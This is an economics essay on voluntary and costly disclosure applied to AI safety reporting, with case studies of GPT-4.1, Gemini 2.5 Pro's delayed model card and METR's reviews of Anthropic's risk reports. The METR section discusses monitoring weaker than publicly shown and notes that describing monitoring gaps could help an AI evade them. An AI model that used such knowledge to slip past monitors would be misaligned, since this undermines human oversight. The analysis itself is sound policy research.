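Suppose that a test costs every developer 10, measured in the same units as the price buyers pay. If buyers think nobody tests, they pay 50 for a silent model. A developer that tests has an even chance of scoring above 50. If it does, it publishes the score and earns 75 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and earns 50. Its average income is 62.5, or 52.5 after paying for the test, so testing is worthwhile, as it would be at any cost below 12.5. Every developer therefore tests, and silence unravels as it does when tests are free.

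The developers are worse off as a result. They earn 50 on average and spend 10 on testing, which leaves 40. They would have kept 50 if they could all have convinced buyers that nobody tested. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary. He distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is sold. In this example, the tests only reveal a score early, so the money is wasted. A real safety test may be worth far more than it costs if it leads the developer to fix the model or keeps a buyer from using it for something dangerous.

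In Shavell's model, some sellers find the information too expensive to acquire. Suppose that half of the developers still pay 10 for a test but the other half pay 60, perhaps because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Buyers can't tell which developers are which. A test can add at most 50 to a developer's average income, and it adds that much only when developers that stay silent earn nothing. Developers that would have to pay 60 therefore never test, while those that pay 10 always do.

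Half of all models are then tested, so the figures are the same as when Dye's model assumes that half are tested by chance. Buyers value a model with no published results at 41.4, and developers publish results for 29.3% of models. A developer with a cheap test earns 58.6 on average, or 48.6 after paying for the test, which is more than the 41.4 it would get by not testing. If it finds a bad score, it can withhold the result, and buyers can't distinguish it from a developer that found the test too expensive.

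Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, also assume that buyers know neither what it costs a firm to acquire information, which varies between firms, nor whether the firm has acquired it. This assumption fits obscure companies better than it fits OpenAI. If buyers know that a particular developer can test cheaply, they have no reason to assume, as they do with other developers, that it may be silent because testing was too expensive.

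Buyers' expectations can also determine whether developers test. Suppose the expensive test costs 30 instead of 60. If buyers expect only developers with cheap tests to use them, a developer that publishes nothing earns 41.4. Testing would raise its average income by only 17.2, so no developer pays 30 for a test. But if buyers expect every developer to test, one that publishes nothing earns nothing. Testing then adds 50, so every developer pays for it. In both cases, developers do what buyers expect, so either expectation can persist. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 could affect testing by changing what customers expect. If they come to accept that a developer needn't report on its lesser models, it has less reason to test them.

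### A duty to publish, but not to test

Suppose a law requires the developers whose tests cost 10 or 60 to publish any result they have. Buyers then value a model with no published result at 50, because it must be untested. A developer that pays 10 for a test can expect to keep 40, compared with 50 if it doesn't test, so nobody tests. The share of models with a published result falls from 29.3% to zero, and buyers learn nothing. Every developer earns 50, more than any of them could expect before the law.

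This example makes the law look worse than it probably would be, because the only use of a score is to set the price of a single sale. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can raise its price and sell more when it learns that its product is safe, and can cut its price when it learns that the product is risky. It gains more from good news than it loses from bad. They write the value of information under mandatory disclosure as

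*E*[*π*(*h*)] − *π*(*E*[*h*])

where *h* is the harm the product does and *π* is the firm's profit when buyers know or expect that level of harm. The first term is the average profit if the firm finds out and publishes, and the second is the profit if everybody has to go by the average harm. The difference is positive, so firms that can test cheaply still do. But information is worth more to a firm that may keep quiet about bad news, and so firms test more under voluntary disclosure.

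Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, since voluntary disclosure produces more good news but lets firms withhold bad news. In an earlier paper, Shavell favours requiring sellers to disclose, because in his model the seller captures the whole benefit of the information and so has the right incentive to acquire it even when it must publish what it finds. Liability also matters, because if firms had to compensate buyers fully for any harm, however careful they had been, buyers would no longer mind how risky a product was and firms wouldn't mind telling them.

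These models assume that before a test, the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. They imagine a seller who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that water underneath it is damaging the foundations. If she would have to give the buyer any surveyor's report, she may choose not to hire a surveyor, and hope the buyer assumes that the house is sound and she saw no reason to check.

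AI developers are often in her position. They have tested earlier models, watched the new one during training and used it inside the company, so they may have a fair idea of how a test would turn out. If developers that expect bad results don't test, untested models are less safe than average, and buyers should pay less than 50 for a model even when they are certain that its developer never tested it. Dye's model, as applied to the Chinese releases, assumed that untested models were as safe as average.

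Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if a buyer can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A business considering building a product on GPT-4.1 could have asked OpenAI that question. If OpenAI had replied only that the model was not a frontier model, the business still wouldn't have known whether the company had investigated and got bad news.

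### Riskier choices before the test

The option to hide a bad result can also affect what a company builds. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) study an agent who picks a project and cares about both how well it turns out and how well an observer thinks it did. The agent can sometimes prove the outcome to the observer. They show that the agent favours riskier projects, even ones that do worse on average.

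Suppose an AI developer can train a model in two ways. A cautious method always produces a safety score of 50. An experimental method produces 90 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 45. The developer cares only about what buyers pay, and buyers can't see which method it used. The developer has a 50% chance of having a result it can publish.

If buyers expect the cautious method, they pay 50 for a model with no published result. A developer that secretly uses the experimental method has a one in four chance of being able to publish a 90. Otherwise it publishes nothing and collects 50, so it earns 60 on average. Buyers will therefore come to expect the experimental method and pay only 30 for a model with no published result. Two thirds of these models have no result to publish and are worth 45 on average, while the developers of the other third are hiding a 0. The developer now earns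 45 on average, less than the 50 it would earn if it could convince buyers that it had been cautious. Switching to the cautious method now would reduce its average to 40, because buyers would still expect the experimental method, and it would earn 50 when it had a result and 30 when it didn't.

A developer that cares about safety for its own sake has less reason to gamble, and in this example it would choose the cautious method if it cared enough. Outside critics can also help. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman add a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project and may also be able to prove how it turned out. The agent's choices are still too risky if it has better access to evidence than the challenger, too cautious if it has worse access, and efficient if the two have equal access.

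For AI, the closest equivalent to a challenger is a rival or a hostile researcher with access to the model. They can test how it responds to jailbreaks as soon as it goes on sale. They are much less able to repeat tests that need specialist staff or a version of the model without its safety training, so a developer is probably more tempted to gamble when only those tests would reveal a failure.

### Do large developers choose not to know?

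A company like OpenAI probably does not often avoid testing just to have nothing to report, because it needs the results to decide whether a model is ready to sell, which safeguards to add and what to fix in the next version. A model that gives dangerous answers to ChatGPT's users is a problem for OpenAI even if it never publishes a score. OpenAI can also hardly assign a model a risk level under its own safety framework without some evidence. Even its statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model implies that it had compared the model's abilities with those of other models.

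*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that tests its product for its own purposes, and finds that secrecy can encourage this testing. Tests are free, and a regulator may withdraw the product. Both the company and the regulator would want an unsafe product withdrawn, but the regulator needs less evidence of danger before acting. If the company can test in private, it will keep testing and withdraw the product if the results are bad enough to meet its own, higher threshold. If the regulator sees every result, the company may stop testing early, because weak evidence of harm could lead the regulator to withdraw a product that the company would still want to sell.

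Private testing can leave both the company and the regulator better off when their standards are far apart and the regulator is inclined to leave the product on sale. If their standards are close, the company would test just as much in public, and secrecy only lets it hide results. The argument that large developers test for their own benefit is therefore most convincing when nobody can make them publish. It is weaker when the law or a court can demand the results, especially if the developer would accept much more risk than the people who would read them.

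A developer also needs a test result only if it might change what the developer does. If the release date is already fixed, a disturbing score the week before is mostly unwelcome, and it could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Ezell and Bucknall argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI companies may have incentives to prevent information about risks from being produced, as well as to conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where large firms had the means to investigate the risks. They discuss compulsory experimentation as one remedy. Unlike a duty to publish existing results, it would directly address a company's choice not to test.

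It is easier to believe that OpenAI skipped some tests of GPT-4.1 than others. If OpenAI had already examined a more capable model for its ability to help with biological weapons, it could reasonably expect GPT-4.1 to be no more dangerous and save the expense of another study. That would be an innocent reason not to test. The same reasoning doesn't work for jailbreaks, because a less capable model may be easier to manipulate and the tests are cheap to automate. GPT-4.1 scored below o3 on StrongReject, a jailbreak test.

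A customer in April 2025 could therefore easily believe that OpenAI had no virology score for GPT-4.1. It was much harder to believe that OpenAI had no jailbreak scores, and by the unraveling argument the customer should have assumed that those scores were bad. The jailbreak scores OpenAI published in May only partly supported that assumption, since the 0.23 was bad but the 0.96 was not.

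## Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro: when publishing has a cost

OpenAI's customers had to guess whether it had tested GPT-4.1 for safety. Google's customers had less to guess about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model released about three weeks earlier, because Google told reporters that it had run safety tests. But Google published no results until 22 days after the release, and nothing on dangerous capabilities until 34 days after. Dye's explanation, that buyers don't know whether a result exists, can account for only a little of that delay, so the case is a useful test of Verrecchia's explanation, that publishing costs the developer something.

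### From "forthcoming" to the full results

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. The company's announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* points out that the announcement never mentions safety. Within days, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

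Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a Google spokesperson first told them on 2 April that Google had completed "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. She said Google had already run the tests and would publish a report at the full launch. Google seems to have treated an experimental release this way before. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its published cards, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released that model only as an experiment.

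Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. It gave the model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, most of them beside rival models' scores. It gave only five safety figures, each showing the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content rules had fallen by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts and 4.2 points on image prompts, but Google did not give the violation rates themselves. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

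Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his two guesses about why results were missing. Google might not have finished testing, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the dangerous-capability results. Google judges these against "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached none of them. But the model had passed an alert threshold for hacking, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early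 warning. It solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones on a new hacking benchmark. Google said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. A longer technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family followed in June.

On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

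Google also told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Google had declined to tell reporters this in April, although it had promised at Seoul to explain how governments took part in its risk assessments. A skeptical reader who took that silence as a sign of an unflattering answer would have been about right.

### How sure could customers be that Google had results?

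They could be fairly sure about ordinary content tests, but had less reason to be sure about tests for weapons and hacking. In early April, the spokesperson mentioned "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which mostly check whether a model follows Google's content rules. Google did list dangerous-capability evaluations in the first card among those it had run before release, but it removed that claim from the May version. There it explained instead that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

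Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. Under that policy, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had finished testing the model for hacking or weapons capabilities, as Bankston suspected. So the uncertainty Dye describes, about whether a company has results to disclose, was small for the content results, which Google published after 22 days, and larger for the dangerous-capability results, which it published after 34.

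### How a cost keeps low scores hidden

Smith credits the costly-disclosure model to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). In the model, everybody knows that the developer has a score, but the developer loses *c* points by publishing it. A developer that publishes a score of 70 therefore keeps 70 − *c*.

If publishing costs 10 and buyers begin by paying 50 for a model with no published score, only developers with scores above 60 publish. The unpublished scores then run from 0 to 60 and average 30, so developers with scores above 40 now gain by publishing. Once they do, the unpublished average drops to 20 and the threshold to 30. The threshold keeps falling, to 25 and then 22.5, but never below 20, so the lowest fifth of developers don't publish. With the threshold at 20, unpublished scores average 10, and a developer with a score of exactly 20 keeps 10 whether it publishes or not.

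For any cost, a developer at the threshold *t* must do equally well either way. It keeps *t* − *c* if it publishes and gets *t*/2, the average silent score, if it doesn't:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

The threshold is twice the cost because buyers value a silent model at 10, since developers with scores as high as 20 stay silent too. A developer with a score of 15 would have only 5 left after the publishing cost of 10, so it does better by staying silent. It would publish if buyers thought a silent model was worthless.

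Most developers stay silent only if publishing is expensive. Half of them stay silent when it costs 25, which is half of what an average model earns. At a cost of 50 nobody publishes, because even a developer with a perfect score would have only 50 left after paying it, and buyers pay that much anyway when no developer publishes. Smith gives the general rule that disclosure stops once the cost reaches the difference between the best value and the average.

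That difference is smaller when models resemble one another. If scores run only from 40 to 60, a cost of 5 stops half of the developers from publishing, and a cost of 10 stops them all. So if leading developers' models are about equally safe, even a modest cost could stop all of them from reporting. In Dye's model, by contrast, the spread of scores does not affect how often developers publish.

Developers as a group also gain nothing from paying the cost. When it is 10, four fifths of them pay it, and their average income falls from 50 to 42. As Smith notes, a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. The public may still gain if other people can use what the developers publish.

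### What silence is worth under each explanation

In early April 2025, the value a buyer should have put on Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety depended on why she thought Google hadn't published a score. If she believed that Google had a score and that publishing it would cost 10, she should have valued the model at 10. If she thought that publishing was free but that there was only an even chance Google had a score, she should have valued it at 41.4.

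The difference is less dramatic when we start from the share of developers that are silent, which is easier to observe than a cost or a probability of testing:

| Share of models without a result | Cost needed (*c*) | Average silent score if silence is due to cost | Lowest published score if silence is due to cost | Average silent score, and lowest published score, in Dye's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
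| 20% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 80 | 44.4 |
| 96.4% | 48.2 | 48.2 | 96.4 | 49.1 |

The last row uses the share of Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no result. If cost were the only reason developers didn't publish, publishing a result would have to cost almost as much as an average model earns, which is hard to believe. Dye's model can explain the same share by assuming only that developers rarely test.

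The published scores would be a better guide than the number of developers that publish. If a cost keeps 80% of developers silent, those that publish all have scores above 80, and every unpublished model is worse than every published one. In Dye's model, developers publish any score above 44.4, and some of the unpublished models are excellent but untested. Google's published results look more like the second pattern. If the cost of publishing had led Google to release only outstanding results, it would hardly have reported that its model had passed an alert threshold for hacking. But Google is only one company, and it had made public promises, which neither model includes.

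*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) offers another way to tell the explanations apart. It adds investors who have some information of their own about a company. In Dye's model, this makes the manager disclose more, as *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* had also found. When a cost is the reason for silence, better-informed investors make the manager disclose less. They are less uncertain about a silent company, so they mark its shares down less, and the manager has less reason to disclose.

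For AI, this would mean that independent testing pushes developers to publish if buyers doubt that the developers have results, but reduces the pressure to publish if the obstacle is the cost of disclosure. Outsiders began testing Gemini 2.5 Pro as soon as it was on the market, and Google published more over the following weeks. That fits Dye's model, the one based on buyers' doubts, slightly better, but the press was also asking for the report.

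### What publishing might have cost Google

Staff time is the most obvious cost of publishing, and probably the smallest. Staff had to write up the results, check them and get the document approved. The tests themselves don't count, because Google says it ran them to decide whether to release its models, so it would have paid for them anyway. The fuller card was 17 pages long, and even if dozens of people had worked on it for a month, the expense would have been trivial for Google.

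Delaying the model's release until the report was ready could have cost Google far more. In a post on X quoted by TIME, Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be the first and the best. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool before the safety report, by 22 days, in February 2025. No public data shows how much a few weeks' delay would have cost either company.

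Legal exposure is harder to judge. A report with dates and scores gives a plaintiff or regulator something to quote, and might show that a company knew of a danger when it sold the model. But Google also exposed itself to complaints by staying silent, since it had promised to report. That promise had little legal force. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that no country enforced the Seoul commitments. In a July parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the British minister Feryal Clark said only that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the developers.

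Publishing a result can also help someone misuse the model, and the pledges allow for this. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish dangerous-capability evaluations as far as it was responsible to do so. The Seoul commitments make an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Both pledges therefore allow for disclosure costs in Verrecchia's sense.

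However, they mostly apply to details. In its fuller card, Google said that experts had asked the model about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that its answers were more detailed than those of earlier models but did not guide a user through all the key steps. Google did not publish the questions or the answers. A customer or regulator could learn a good deal from the conclusion alone, and a terrorist very little. The danger of misuse can therefore explain why Google left out the transcripts, but not why it did not publish the conclusion for 34 days.

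Google keeps the prompts for some of its tests from the team that builds the model, so that the team can't tune the model to pass them. If Google published these prompts, they would soon end up in training data and the tests would lose their value. Again, Google could still publish the scores without the prompts.

Finally, publishing may help rivals. Smith distinguishes news about one firm's strengths from news about the whole market. A firm that reveals it has a cheap production method may deter competitors, so it gains twice by disclosing. A firm that reveals strong demand for a product that others could also sell encourages them to enter the market. Safety results could be either kind. A low rate of harmful answers is good news for Google alone, but a description of how Google achieved it would help other developers too. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news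 may provoke an outsider into harming the firm, so in some cases the firm publishes only middling results. A very high hacking score might work like that, since it would attract both customers and regulators.

Little evidence suggests that Google was guarding its results from competitors. The first card included benchmark scores that showed where Google was behind. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gives security as a reason for withholding details of its training data, arguing that detailed reporting could expose it to attacks on that data and on privacy. That argument has no obvious bearing on the safety scores of a finished model.

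### When bad results cost more to publish

Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that it assumes the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the firm has to report. For AI developers, the cost probably depends on the finding. A developer can safely publish that its model can't help with a biological weapon. If it reports that the model can help, people may learn which model to use, regulators may step in, and the developer may have to give a longer explanation.

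We can add this to the example by making the cost fall steadily from 20 for a score of 0 to nothing for a score of 100. It still averages 10 over all developers. The condition for the threshold becomes

*t* − (20 − 0.2*t*) = *t*/2

which gives *t* = 28.6, compared with 20 when every developer pays 10. More developers stay silent because the cost falls mainly on those with the least to gain from publishing. Buyers should therefore be wary of accepting that a developer has a good reason for silence and concluding that its result is probably average. The reason can be perfectly good and the result bad, because the danger that justifies the secrecy is also the bad news.

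### Why the delay lasted weeks and then disappeared

In Verrecchia's model, a developer either publishes or stays silent for good. Google published late, so either the cost of publishing must have fallen between March and late April, or the pressure to publish must have risen. The most natural explanation for a falling cost is that the report wasn't ready in March.

Suppose a model has a score of 70 and sells for a year before a better one replaces it. If the developer delays the launch by 34 days to finish the report, it loses 34 days of sales, or 6.5 points out of 70. If it launches immediately and reports 34 days later, it loses only the difference between 70 and what buyers pay for a model without a report during that time. The loss is 5.6 points with skeptical buyers who pay 10, 1.9 points with naive buyers who pay 50, and nothing with buyers who ignore safety. The developer therefore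 loses less by launching before the report is ready, as long as buyers will pay something for the model without it.

But the developer could have the report ready on launch day by starting earlier or putting more people on it. If buyers were skeptical, that would be worth 5.6 points, or 8% of the year's sales. Google could surely have produced its 17-page report for less than that. This kind of cost explains a delay only if buyers weren't discounting the model much, and in March 2025 most of Gemini's users weren't paying for it.

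Google's later record supports this reading. It released the four main Gemini Flash models of 2026, which are smaller and cheaper than its flagship, in 106 days, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google DeepMind dates the model cards for the first and last of them 19 May and 2 September, which are also 106 days apart. Shao confirms that the last, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on 2 September. The date on a card is when Google last updated it, so a card dated on launch day can't have been late.

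Google has also been prompt with larger models. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate safety report, came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated 19 February 2026, and its card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026. A card published promptly may still be incomplete, and Google's cards for its smaller models may contain little new testing. But since Google could publish a card every few weeks in 2026, it could probably have published one for its most important model in March 2025.

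Reporting may have become easier with practice, since Google now has a template and a standard set of tests. Pressure to report has also grown, first from reporters and politicians in 2025 and then from new laws. The dates don't show which mattered more, but they do show that a developer can report promptly and still release models quickly.

A small cost and weak pressure from buyers also reinforce each other. Suppose buyers care about safety, but each point of it changes the price they pay by only *w* points. Publishing costs *c*, so the condition becomes *wt* − *c* = *wt*/2, and the threshold is 2*c*/*w*. If safety counts in full (*w* = 1), a cost of 2 keeps only the lowest 4% of developers from publishing. At *w* = 0.05, the same cost stops 80%, and a cost of 2.5 stops everybody. Neither the cost nor the buyers' lack of interest would have much effect alone. With no cost, developers would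 publish for even the slightest gain.

This combination seems to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro best. Google wanted to launch quickly, finishing the report took some effort, and few users were likely to leave over a missing document. There is little sign in the results that Google was hiding something terrible. They were mixed, with an early warning on hacking but no critical level reached, and Google published them though no law required it to.

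### Passages that only METR could read

A developer can also publish a report with parts redacted, so readers know for certain that it has more information. Banerjee and colleagues give redactions in published contracts as an example of silence that can't be due to a lack of information. Normally nobody outside the company can check whether the hidden text was bad news, but in AI an outside reviewer sometimes can.

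METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its drafts both with and without redactions. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic again shared evidence that it had not made public.

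Anthropic's next big report, from August 2026, was much longer. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains part of it, describes a 186-page report on misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

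METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

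Anthropic could have had an honest reason to withhold those examples. A description of what a monitoring system misses would help anyone trying to evade it, including a future AI model that had read the description. The worse the monitoring, the more the description would help them, so publishing worse results could do more harm. A reader who accepted that the examples were sensitive, and assumed they were otherwise typical, would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

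Redacted material isn't always bad, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. Most of the hidden material seems to have been irrelevant. But an ordinary reader who sees a blank can't tell whether it hides something bad or something irrelevant, and the company might give the same reason for both.

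A reviewer can tell readers roughly how good the hidden material is without revealing it. Suppose the material is equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 100, and publishing it would be so dangerous that no developer does. Readers' best guess is then 50. If a reviewer may announce whether the material is better or worse than average, their best guess becomes 75 or 25. Developers with good hidden material then have a reason to invite a reviewer, and once enough of them do, readers can assume 25 for a developer that could have invited one and didn't. Unraveling starts again, but readers learn only whether the material is better or worse than average, not its exact score.

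Anthropic invited a reviewer and got an unfavorable verdict on its monitoring. A company determined to hide bad news would have tried to avoid that, though Anthropic may have expected a better verdict or thought that refusing would look worse. METR's reviews can also change what the public sees. After its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along similar lines. But a reviewer can correct the public's impression only with material that the company agrees to share. If Anthropic had withheld the monitoring examples from METR as well as from the public, METR might have formed the same opinion of the monitoring as everyone else.

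## Experiments and film releases: do people treat silence as bad news?

Dye's and Verrecchia's explanations both assume that buyers lower their opinion of a silent developer's model by the right amount. But a developer could also stay silent because its customers never think about what silence means. Economists have looked for such naive buyers in laboratory experiments, where they can see exactly what a seller is hiding, and among film audiences, because studios sometimes refuse to show critics a film before it opens.

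### How much naive buyers let a developer hide

Suppose again that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, every developer has one, and publishing is free. This time a share *n* of buyers are naive and value a silent model at 50, the average of all models. The rest value it correctly at *t*/2, where *t* is the disclosure threshold. If the price of a silent model is the average of the two valuations, weighted by the number of buyers of each kind, a developer with a score of exactly *t* earns the same either way when

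*t* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*) × *t*/2

which gives *t* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*).

If half the buyers are naive, the threshold is 33.3. A third of developers stay silent, and their models sell for 33.3 although they are worth only 16.7 on average. If all buyers are naive, the threshold is 50 and half the developers stay silent.

The threshold for publishing can't rise above 50, the average score. The price of a model with no published score is an average of 50 and some lower number, so a developer whose model scores above 50 always gains by publishing. Buyers' naivety alone therefore can't explain why a developer would withhold an above-average result.

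Dye's model has the same limit and almost the same formula. The threshold when half of the buyers are naive is the same as when every buyer is skeptical but developers test only three quarters of their models. But Dye's buyers, like Verrecchia's, pay the right price on average for models without published results, while buyers in a partly naive market pay too much. So if naivety is the explanation, we should find customers who are disappointed with the models they bought.

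When scores are evenly spread, buyers' naivety can explain silence from at most half of developers, far short of the 95% of Chinese releases with no safety disclosure. It can explain more if most scores are low. Suppose that 80% of AI agents deserve a score of 20 and the rest deserve 95, so that the average is 35. If a developer stays silent, even a few naive buyers raise the price of its agent above 20, so the 80% of developers with low scores stay silent. Staufer and colleagues found a similar share, with no internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents.

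Naive buyers also raise the threshold when disclosure is costly. If publishing costs *c*, the threshold becomes (100*n* + 2*c*)/(1 + *n*). A cost of 10 gives a threshold of 20 when every buyer is skeptical, 46.7 when half are naive, and 60 when all are. In the last case, even some developers with above-average scores stay silent.

### Knowing that sellers hide things, but not which ones

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes a general form of this naivety. A "cursed" player knows how often other people take each action but underestimates how much those people's actions depend on what they know.

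Their example is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to either party, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell at that price only if it is a lemon. A cursed buyer puts some weight, χ, on the idea that the seller's willingness to sell is unrelated to the car's condition. She therefore thinks a car offered at that price has a χ/2 chance of being good, and values it at $1,500 times χ. If χ is above two thirds, she values the car at more than its price and buys it, even though any car the seller will sell her is a lemon.

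Applied to safety scores, the theory gives the threshold 100χ/(1 + χ), the same formula as before, so it makes no difference to a developer whether half of its customers are completely naive or every customer is half naive. Under the theory, a buyer may know that most developers publish nothing. Her mistake is to overlook that the silent ones tend to have worse results.

Competition between sellers may protect buyers who can't work out for themselves what a seller's silence means. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that unsophisticated buyers can still learn the truth if the parties with the evidence have sufficiently opposed interests. For example, an AI developer could run a jailbreak test on a silent rival's model and publish the score.

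### Secret numbers from 1 to 5

In an experiment published in 2021, Jin and colleagues tested whether people are skeptical enough for unraveling to happen when nothing else prevents it. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it or withhold it but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, saw either the number or a blank, and knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report it. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

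The receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess, 90 if he was off by one, and much less for bigger misses. The sender's pay depended only on the guess. She earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if he guessed 1. If unraveling worked, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take a blank to mean 1. A completely naive receiver would guess 3.

The main sessions took place at Harvard Business School, where 324 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds with randomly changing partners. Some players kept the same role throughout, while others could switch between sender and receiver from round to round. After every round, one group with changing roles also learned the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and how much they had earned.

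| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
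| True average behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Unraveling was extensive but incomplete. Senders nearly always reported a 4 or a 5 and usually reported a 3, but they hid more than half of the 2s. Receivers were skeptical of silence and guessed well below 3, but without feedback they still overestimated the hidden numbers by about half a point. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect a slightly higher guess if she hid it.

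The result held up in several variations. Jin and colleagues ran the game with another 212 people at New York University. When the sender reported nothing, receivers guessed 2.08 on average, while the true average was 1.63. In a version with ten possible secret numbers, they guessed 3.42 and the true average was 2.62. Multiplying the stakes by ten made no clear difference to the share of possible earnings that receivers lost. This suggests that large customers won't necessarily interpret silence better just because they have more money at risk.

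Jin and colleagues found far too little kindness and confusion among receivers to explain their high guesses after a blank. They estimated both from the mistakes some players made when guessing numbers they had been shown. A low guess costs the sender money, so if receivers were guessing high to be kind, their guesses should fall when they play against a computer. When 26 of the New York players did this, their guesses rose slightly, though the change was not statistically significant.

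### What the players believed

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had done. Senders understood receivers well. Those with fixed roles estimated the average guess after a blank at 2.27, close to the actual 2.24. In every group, more than 85% of senders' decisions fitted their own stated beliefs, so they seem to have withheld low numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high.

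Receivers understood senders less well. Without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 42%. They also underestimated how often senders had reported a 3. As a result, they thought too many of the blank reports were hiding 2s and 3s, and too few were hiding 1s. Many of these receivers had also played as senders, and had presumably hidden plenty of low numbers themselves.

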